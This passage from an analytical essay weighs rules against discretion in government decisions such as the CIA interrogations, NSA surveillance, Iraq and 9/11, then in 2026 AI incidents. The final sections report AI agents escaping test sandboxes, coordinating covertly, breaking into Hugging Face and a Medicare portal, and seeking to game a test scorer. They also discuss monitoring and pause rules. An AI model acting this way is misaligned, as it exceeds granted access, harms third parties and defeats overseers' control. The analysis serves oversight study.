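Rules and precommitment would probably have improved the decision about al-Qahtani's interrogation. The objections were already in writing, the reviewers had the relevant facts, and Rumsfeld gave way when one lawyer pressed him. A few weeks' delay would have mattered little because al-Qahtani's information was already a year old.

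The CIA's programme is a harder case because its managers regularly overrode their own medical staff and interrogators, and sometimes told them not to put their concerns in writing. A duty to consult the FBI would have added one more objection for them to override. They might well have followed every internal procedure, as they did with the legal review, and still made the same mistake. At the start, they faced no reviewer who could read the cables and stop the programme. The inspector general came closest to filling that role. The CIA told him nothing until a detainee had died, and its staff gave him some wrong information, but his 2004 review still led the agency to suspend the techniques for a time.

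Congress had even less information. The Senate committee's leaders first heard about the techniques in September 2002, after the CIA had used them. The full committee didn't hear until September 2006, when 117 of the 119 detainees had already entered custody. After learning the details, Congress voted in February 2008 to hold the CIA to the army's interrogation manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. A frightened Congress might have approved the programme in 2002. The failure of secret briefings to a handful of members is not much evidence either way, since the information they got was inaccurate and came too late.

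Procedure would not necessarily have ruled out coercion either, because someone who thinks coercion works can design a careful procedure for using it. Sheie (2006), a serving air force major, criticised detainee policy in *The Evolution of Warfare, the Laws of War, and the Ethical Implications* and wanted the United States to adopt the Geneva rules in full. But he also proposed a due-process framework for the limited use of coercive techniques.

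In 2009 President Obama issued an executive order restricting all interrogations to the methods in the army manual, but any successor could cancel it. Congress put the restriction into law in 2015. The Pentagon can still revise the manual, but it has to publish the changes 30 days before they take effect, and the changes may not allow force or the threat of force.

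## Surveillance, the Iraq war and the day of the attacks

Outsiders learned about the CIA's interrogations too late for anyone to see what earlier scrutiny would have done. The secret surveillance programme offers better evidence, because the White House kept almost every lawyer out of it for about two years and then had to let some in.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needed an order from a special court to intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to do so without one. The NSA then intercepted the content of international phone calls and emails and collected records of which phone numbers and internet addresses had been in contact with each other, according to a review by the inspectors general of five agencies (Offices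 of Inspectors General, 2009). Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and the last one expired in February 2007. The government partly declassified the inspectors general's review in 2015 after The New York Times sued.

### One lawyer

Bush himself decided which officials outside the surveillance programme's daily operations could know about it. According to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access until he left in May 2003. His superior, Jay Bybee, didn't know that Yoo was writing opinions on the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned that the programme existed. He later asked the White House, without success, to give access to his deputy and his chief of staff.

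Each renewal followed a procedure. Analysts assessed the terrorist threat, lawyers considered whether it was serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable, and the attorney general signed. At first the analysts didn't know what their assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, that included a recommendation to continue the programme. If an assessment wasn't compelling enough, the CIA's lawyers asked the analysts for revisions or more information about threats. Staff came to call the assessments "scary memos", and no director ever refused to sign one. The inspector general who examined the later memos found the process reasonable and the evidence of a threat strong. But that evidence didn't show that the programme reduced the threat, and the CIA had no procedure for finding out whether it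 did.

The lawyers who took over from Yoo found serious flaws in his opinions. He had argued that Congress never clearly meant FISA to limit the president in matters of national security. But he had not mentioned a section of the law that lifts the warrant requirement for only 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant to limit the president even in wartime. Yoo had also misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a misimpression.

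In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify parts of the programme. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, with the White House counsel certifying that it was legal. Comey drafted a resignation letter, as did Robert Mueller, the FBI director, and Jack Goldsmith, who now ran the Office of Legal Counsel. On 12 March Comey told Bush about the legal objections and got the impression that Bush hadn't been fully informed of them, although Bush's staff had known for weeks. Five days later Bush stopped the activities that the department couldn't justify.

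This is a better case for Holmes than most. The Office of Legal Counsel normally has several lawyers review each opinion. The White House had made that impossible, and once reviewers got the facts, they found the errors within months. They had to threaten to resign, and the threat probably worked because resignations in an election year would have alerted Congress and the public. But the errors they found were in the legal case for the programme. Nobody in March 2004 was arguing that it didn't work, and in July the surveillance court allowed the NSA to resume collecting internet records in bulk, the activity at the centre of the dispute. The episode is good evidence that wider review made the programme more lawful, but weaker evidence that it made the NSA better at finding terrorists.

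### What the surveillance was worth

The secrecy seems to have made the programme less useful even to the agencies that had access. CIA officers told their inspector general that too many of the people who knew about it were senior managers and too few were working-level staff. The CIA gave officers no formal training beyond the first briefing. FBI agents complained that the leads contained too little detail, and agents who ran counterterrorism work in the field said nobody had ranked the leads by importance. These findings support Holmes's argument that the executive can't hide from Congress and the courts without also hiding from itself.

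Most of the leads had no connection to terrorism. GantNews, a local news site, reports that an FBI study found 1.2 per cent of the tips from the programme's early years had made a significant contribution. Charlie Savage writes in *Declassified Report Shows Doubts About Value of N.S.A.'s Warrantless Spying* (The New York Times, 2015) that such a contribution could be identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant. Savage adds that the FBI later reviewed the leads it got from the warrantless wiretapping between August 2004 and January 2006 and found none useful.

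A rate of 1.2 per cent is about one lead in 83. If an agent hypothetically spent two days on each lead, every significant contribution would take about 167 days of work. That might be worthwhile if the lead exposed a bomber, and Mueller told the inspectors general that a low success rate didn't make a programme worthless. This is a fair point, especially since we don't know how often ordinary tips lead anywhere, but the agents could have spent those days on something else. The programme also intruded on people with no link to terrorism. emptywheel's *Did FBI Stall an IG Review of Innocent Americans* quotes a passage of the declassified review which says that the FBI investigated many such people in the United States and kept personal information about them.

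The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general couldn't reach a conclusion, because the CIA hadn't kept track of how it used the information.

Defenders of the programme measure its value differently. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when it began, said it would almost certainly have led the government to Khalid Almihdhar and Nawaf Alhazmi, two of the September 11 hijackers, if it had existed earlier. The NSA's deputy director valued it for the confidence that somebody was watching the gap between foreign and domestic intelligence. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse of the programme.

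The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, tested claims like Hayden's in its 2014 report on the bulk collection of domestic telephone records. This collection had grown out of the programme, and the surveillance court had approved it since 2006. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group and wasn't planning an attack. The NSA already knew the number of the house in Yemen that Almihdhar was calling, so the government could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to that number alone.

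Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its recommendation to end the collection. Brand argued that a programme meant to prevent attacks should be assessed over the longer term, not just on whether it has already stopped one. Cook thought the records helped investigators decide whom to focus on. These are reasonable objections to judging a programme after a year or two, but by 2014 the government had been collecting the records for more than twelve years, and it had every reason to show the Board its best cases.

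The surveillance court is a mixed example of an external check. It heard only the government's side and repeatedly renewed the telephone programme. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been comparing new records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. Judge Reggie Walton then required the NSA to get the court's approval for its searches until the agency fixed the problem. The court had the power to catch the violation from the start, but for almost three years it relied on the NSA's inaccurate description of its own work.

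Congress also knew little about the wiretapping programme. The NSA counted 17 briefings to members of Congress and their staff before The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and Hayden said nobody at any briefing had suggested stopping it. But in July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without consulting staff or lawyers.

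After the wiretapping became public, Congress debated it and in 2008 passed a law giving the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed. An open debate in 2001 might have warned al-Qaeda, as Posner could argue, but Congress was already amending FISA that October as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The programme also became harder to keep secret because officials doubted it was legal. The Times said that nearly a dozen current and former officials had talked to its reporters because of such concerns.

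### The weapons Iraq didn't have

The government chose when to start the Iraq war, whereas it could claim that it had to start the surveillance within weeks. The United States invaded in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. In 2005 a commission led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican-appointed judge, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

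The worst source was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him, many about mobile biological weapons factories. The Robb-Silberman Commission found that the American defence officials who circulated the reports made no real attempt to check his reliability. The Germans didn't let the CIA question him before the war, and the only American official who had met him had doubts about him. In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing his story, and CIA officers argued about it that winter. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later said he hadn't heard about these doubts. Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003, and the CIA withdrew them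 more than a year later.

The intelligence agencies had a procedure for bad sources. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that another Iraqi defector was a fabricator. But the agency didn't withdraw the reports he had already supplied, so analysts kept using them, and his claims appeared in the main intelligence estimate that October and in Powell's speech. Requiring someone to recall the reports might have prevented this with almost no effort.

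The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But it had no authority to examine how Bush and his officials used the intelligence, so its report is much better evidence about the intelligence itself than about the decision to invade.

UN inspectors came closest of the reviewers to catching the error, and they had evidence of their own. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before leaving in March. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and nothing to support Curveball's account at a site he had described. They couldn't prove that Iraq had no weapons, and Iraq had deceived inspectors before. Still, the official case grew weaker with each month of inspections. The army couldn't stay ready in the Gulf indefinitely, but nobody has shown that waiting a few more months would have been dangerous.

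Holmes writes that no book or article on the months before the war documents any serious debate about whether to invade, even inside the executive branch. Tenet's memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), largely agrees. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, disputes this in *War and Decision* (2008). He points out that Rumsfeld wrote a memo in October 2002 listing 29 things that could go wrong, including a failure to find any weapons. Powell had also warned Bush that summer about the consequences of an invasion and persuaded him to go to the United Nations first. So Holmes's claim is a little too strong. Officials did discuss the risks and the timing, but there is no record of a meeting at which Bush asked his advisers to argue for and against the war itself.

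### The vote in October

Congress approved the Iraq war in October 2002, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, which is the obvious objection to Holmes. He answers that the administration observed the form of the procedure without its substance. Presidents are required to go to Congress so that they have to defend their reasons to people who can reject them, and Holmes thinks that Bush never really had to.

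Holmes offers two explanations for this. One is that the executive deceived key members of Congress. He cites Barton Gellman's *Angler* (2008), which reports that Cheney won over Dick Armey, the doubtful House majority leader, with alarming private claims that the intelligence didn't support. The other is that members were afraid, because they didn't want responsibility for such a momentous choice and many voters believed that Saddam had helped carry out the September 11 attacks.

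Deception and fear probably both influenced the vote. Better information could have countered the deception, but it would have done little about the fear. Members of Congress couldn't have known about the German warning, but they also didn't use all the information they had. Senate Democrats had demanded the October intelligence estimate, which the administration hadn't asked for. It ran to about 90 pages and included dissents from the State and Energy Departments about the nuclear evidence. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, knew the classified evidence and voted no.

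Congress had the authority and the opportunity to refuse. The invasion was five months away, and 156 members voted against the resolution. Democrats controlled the Senate, so the president's party couldn't have forced the resolution through, yet 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted for it. The vote should therefore count as a failure of an external check. Excluding it because the debate was poor would make Holmes's thesis impossible to refute, unless he had a way to judge the debate that didn't depend on its outcome.

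Holmes could defend a narrower claim, that outside review improves decisions when the reviewers have evidence the executive doesn't control. The UN inspectors and the judges who tested the evidence against Guantánamo detainees both fit this claim. It can also be tested, since it would be false if well-informed outsiders did no better than poorly informed ones. But it gives much less support to merely requiring Congress to vote.

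Holmes says that a better process would have discredited the supposed link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, through either a serious congressional inquiry before the war or a semi-public trial of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks. An inquiry might have done so, since by February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency already doubted a main source for that link, a prisoner who later withdrew his claims. But a trial could not have taken place in time, because the United States and Pakistan captured Mohammed on 1 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion.

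### Disbanding the Iraqi army

The decision to disband Iraq's army is stronger evidence for the competence claim than the decision to invade, though it concerns internal procedure. On 12 March 2003 Bush and his senior advisers agreed to keep much of the army and use it for reconstruction. On 23 May Paul Bremer, the American administrator in Baghdad, disbanded it. Michael Gordon's *Fateful Choice on Iraq Army Bypassed Debate* (2008), in The New York Times, reports that neither Powell nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a chance to comment. Bremer had told Rumsfeld about the plan and mentioned it in a letter to Bush, who replied supportively. Holmes notes that neither Bush nor Rumsfeld could later remember how or why the decision was made.

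Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their jobs, and many American officers blamed the order for strengthening the insurgency. Bremer argued that the army had already gone home, that its Shia conscripts wouldn't have returned to serve under their old officers, and that recalling those officers would have alarmed the Shia and the Kurds. He may be right, in which case a formal order to abolish the army did little except insult its members. The people Bremer bypassed included commanders who were already talking to Iraqi officers about bringing units back. Consulting them would have taken days. The government had followed the proper procedure ten weeks earlier and reached the opposite decision.

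### The wall

The September 11 attacks provide better cases for the critics of rules. The best known is the "wall" between the FBI agents who gathered intelligence and the agents and prosecutors who built criminal cases. FISA surveillance orders were easier to get than ordinary criminal warrants, so courts and the Justice Department worried that prosecutors would use FISA orders to get around the Constitution. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for how intelligence agents could share what they learned. The bipartisan 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report that officials misunderstood and misapplied these procedures almost at once. Many agents came to believe they could share far less than the rules allowed.

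In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Almihdhar had entered the United States. A New York agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, wanted to join the search. An FBI analyst told him that he couldn't, because he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The FBI assigned the search as a routine lead to a single, less experienced intelligence agent, who hadn't found Almihdhar by 11 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had been wrong about the rules, and that the New York agent could have searched for Almihdhar as part of the *Cole* case.

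So the wall did harm, though we can't tell whether a larger search would have found him in time. The rule was at fault as well as the misunderstanding of it, because people have to apply rules as they understand them. A complicated rule with penalties for breaking it and none for being too cautious will tend to grow stricter in practice. In 2001 the surveillance court had barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it because of errors in applications, and other agents had noticed. Anyone who proposes new checks on an agency has to expect this kind of overcaution.

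Some of the failure had nothing to do with the wall. The CIA learned in early 2000 that Almihdhar had an American visa, and later that Alhazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't put either man on a watchlist until August 2001. Congress removed much of the wall within seven weeks of the attacks.

### The morning of 11 September

The rules for hijackings were worse than the wall, because even people who understood and followed them perfectly would have failed. A controller who suspected a hijacking was supposed to tell a supervisor, who would tell Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for help. If the defence secretary approved, fighters would follow the airliner at a distance and watch it. The planners had assumed that the hijacked aircraft would stay visible on radar, that officials would have time to pass messages up and down the chain of command,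 and that nobody would crash the aircraft on purpose. The 9/11 Commission called the protocol "unsuited in every respect for what was about to happen".

| Flight | When the air defence sector heard of the hijacking | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 9:34 (as missing) | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The military got more warning about American 11 than about any other hijacked plane, and it came that early only because controllers in Boston broke protocol and telephoned the air defence sector directly. Another old procedure sent three fighters from Langley in Virginia the wrong way. The air defence sector wanted them to go north towards Baltimore, but they followed a standard flight plan east over the Atlantic. Their lead pilot later said he had been thinking of a Russian attack from the sea. When American 77 hit the Pentagon,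 the fighters were about 150 miles away.

The executive's own discretion worked no better. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners. Cheney and Bush said that Bush had agreed to this in an earlier telephone call. The last hijacked aircraft had already crashed when Cheney gave the order. It reached the air defence sector at 10:31, but the officers there didn't pass it to the pilots because they weren't sure what the pilots should do with it. Leaders in Washington believed that the fighters overhead had permission to fire, but the pilots had orders only to identify aircraft. Meanwhile, other pilots took off from Andrews, near Washington, with permission to shoot that had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Bush and Cheney told the 9/11 Commission that they hadn't known about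 those fighters.

A president can decide in seconds to shoot down an airliner, but dozens of people then have to relay the decision, identify the right aircraft and know what counts as permission. On the day of the attacks, they had no rehearsed procedure for this, so they had nothing they could safely act on. The escape fire at Mann Gulch failed to save Dodge's men for much the same reason.

The most successful decision of the morning was also improvised. At about 9:45 the FAA's command centre ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Ben Sliney, who gave the order, was on his first day as national operations manager, though he had long experience of air traffic control. No FAA official had given such an order in an emergency before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident.

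Posner could fairly cite the grounding as evidence for discretion, since no rule required Sliney to order it, and waiting for the cabinet's approval would have kept thousands of aircraft in the air. But it also fits Holmes's view that drilled routines make improvisation possible. Controllers divert flights and halt departures whenever a storm closes an airport, so they already had the skills to carry out the order. There was also a partial precedent. In the early 1960s the air force grounded civil aircraft for several hours at a time during air defence exercises, although it announced those closures well in advance.

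The passengers on United 93 also had to improvise. Airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, which had usually been the safest policy. Then passengers learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown into the World Trade Center, and realised that the policy no longer made sense. According to the 9/11 Commission, they discussed what to do, and one caller said they were voting on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked at 9:57, about half an hour after the hijacking began, and the hijackers crashed the aircraft in a Pennsylvania field before it could reach Washington. In *Who Defended the Country?* (2002), Elaine Scarry contrasts the passengers with the Pentagon, which couldn't defend even its own building. She draws too large a lesson about national defence from one flight, but the passengers do show that people in a sudden, unfamiliar emergency can sometimes find time to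 consult each other.

Posner is right that the hijacking protocol was worthless on September 11. But the people who improvised well that morning were air traffic controllers, a manager and passengers, who had better information than the president and could act without his permission. The novelty of the attack is therefore a good argument for letting people close to the facts depart from a rule, but a much weaker one for courts and Congress to defer to the president afterwards, since neither contributed to that morning's failures.

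The attack was also easier to imagine than it seemed. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France airliner in Algiers, and French officials believed that they meant to crash it in Paris. American air defence planners had rehearsed for hijacked aircraft used as weapons, but they assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad. Early in 2001 military planners rejected as unrealistic an exercise in which terrorists would fly a hijacked airliner into the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the government should find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". This would be a second-order rule for new dangers, and it would require fairly few resources. But planners can imagine far more attacks than anyone could prepare for, and before September 2001 they had no obvious reason to give this one high priority.

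## AI incidents and company commitments in 2025 and 2026

AI developers had imagined for years that a model might break out of a test, and several had written down what they would do as their models grew more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models broke out of the test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Thanks to computer logs, what the models did is almost as well documented as a plane crash, but much less is public about why the people in charge acted as they did.

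### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working as agents, so each could use software tools and pursue a task for a long time without a person guiding every step. OpenAI had confined them to sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the dates in this table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

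| Date in 2026 | Event | Prior rule behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes on a shared software store and reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team notices some of this. | None published |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. | None published |
| 5–7 July | The store has crashed. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and restart the tests. | None published |
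| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. | |
| 19 July | Another alert. OpenAI begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later. | None published |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face, blocks the test and informs the public. | None published |
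| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. | None published |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release. | None published |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, a different model. | Safety framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run. | New security requirements |

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been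 solved by any model. Those tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed with each other, so checking the test more carefully might have prevented much of the trouble.

The decision on 27 June matters most because it came two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff had found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. It admits that leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the importance of the messages in early July, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

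OpenAI's staff may not have skipped any procedure. The company had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it started adding a protocol for misbehaving models only after the attack. At Guantánamo, by contrast, the army already had a suitable hearing and the president dispensed with it. OpenAI's staff used their discretion, apparently without being frightened or short of time, and misjudged the danger. This is some evidence for having a rule. The evidence would be stronger if a rule had existed, because nobody knows what rule OpenAI would have written in the spring, before it had seen what agents could do together.

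A rule that only required staff to stop might not have been enough either. On 5 July they took the store offline and closed the holes they had found. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. Some of these agents ran on a model that could reach the message board and the internet while OpenAI was training it, and that training had sometimes rewarded similar tricks. Repairing the store could not undo that training. OpenAI needed a condition for restarting, such as evidence that the agents could no longer get out.

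Waiting for that evidence would have done little harm, because the only deadline for the test was OpenAI's own. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a break-in would do 100 times as much harm as stopping the test. If stopping would prevent a break-in, staff should then stop whenever they think the chance of one is above 1 per cent, even if they think it unlikely.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary now alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 19 July, agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems between the alert and the shutdown. A 30-minute limit would have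 prevented much of that if the alert had counted as serious enough to trigger the rule.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders haven't confirmed this, and an alert alone would have achieved little, since staff had explained one away in June. The new rule has weaknesses too. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers, which gives the company a reason to do less of it. Staff who get many false alarms may stop taking them seriously, much as busy nurses skip the second check. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, which would be a stronger precommitment than a rule that relies on a tired engineer to act.

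### What outsiders could examine

METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some editing decisions.

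Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited METR's review to 7–13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The review's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its staff did on 27 June, the decision most relevant to whether rules help.

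OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. METR, despite its limited access, concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blames OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggests requiring this by law after serious incidents if companies won't agree. METR has asked for something similar, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It has documented 44 incidents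 in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

### Late notice in the Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI found out in August, at least a month later, and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks after finding out.

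The first part of this delay was a failure to notice, which better monitoring might have shortened, and the second was slowness in passing on the news. Neither was due to a slow legislature or a cautious court. OpenAI may have needed some of the time before it passed on the news to be sure of its facts, because it was reviewing a huge number of old agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October this review had led the company to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

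Still, OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day that it found evidence of a connection, so it could act quickly when it chose to. Hugging Face was already investigating the attack, which made the connection easier to confirm. A deadline for warning the owner of an affected system would have suited both cases. This first-order rule doesn't require predicting which system agents will enter, and a company could meet the deadline with a preliminary warning while it kept checking. A false warning would waste some of the owner's time, but a late one delays the owner in looking for damage and closing the security gap.

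### Safety frameworks as promises

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases mostly concern rules that OpenAI lacked. AI companies have also published precommitments, usually called safety frameworks, which set the safeguards a model must have based on what it can do. The company names a dangerous ability before any model has it and promises not to go past that point without adequate protection. This doesn't require the company to foresee a particular accident, which nobody can do, but it works only if the company has chosen the right danger and can't easily undo its promise.

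OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce that risk sufficiently during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. For hacking, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

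The threshold is written like a rule, but the requirement it triggers is a standard, because someone has to judge whether safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same revision, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly.

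Frameworks like this have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. That June, OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. But neither company had to stop work for long, so these commitments were fairly easy to keep.

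### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Of all the pauses in 2026, this one followed a prior rule most closely. OpenAI had published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and it acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

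On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in that attack, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

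Reaching the Critical threshold doesn't prevent a release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Holding back such a model would carry its own risk, because flaws like these might stay open until an attacker found them.

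The framework had much less effect on the July attack. Its requirement for safeguards during development applies to models rated Critical, and OpenAI says Astra is the first to receive that rating, so the requirement didn't formally cover the models that broke into Hugging Face. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework focused mainly on powerful models in public use, but the harm came from a less powerful model during testing. OpenAI conceded in August that it needed to go beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun to rewrite it.

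It is also debatable whether the models in the July attack were below the Critical threshold. OpenAI's report describes agents that found new flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments" without anyone directing them. That seems close to the second definition of Critical. OpenAI could reply that the threshold applies to a single model, whereas the attack involved hundreds of agents working together and using passwords that other people had carelessly left in public. Both readings are reasonable, and under the framework OpenAI decides which one to use.

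So OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the attack looks like a discretionary decision. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it needed time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place.

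### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised more explicitly, in its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 onward, to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that drops this promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

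Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its rivals raced ahead. This is a serious argument because a company's commitment can help its rivals, which was not a risk when Ulysses had his crew tie him up.

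Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told Time that he understood the change but worried that without a fixed tripwire, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that makes people stop. His worry fits the events at OpenAI between May and July, when each sign of trouble was a little worse than the last and nobody stopped the tests for long. The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic's pledge would have mattered most when stopping was hardest, and fear of falling behind is exactly the pressure that such a pledge is meant to counter.

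Dropping the pledge shows that it was a weak precommitment, since Anthropic could repeal it without breaking it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would refuse to pause, or that pausing unilaterally would have been wise. OpenAI kept its Critical threshold and acted on it in August, but that threshold requires less than Anthropic's pledge did. OpenAI can comply by improving its safeguards while most of its work continues, and it decides when they are good enough.

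### The September pause and a shelved release

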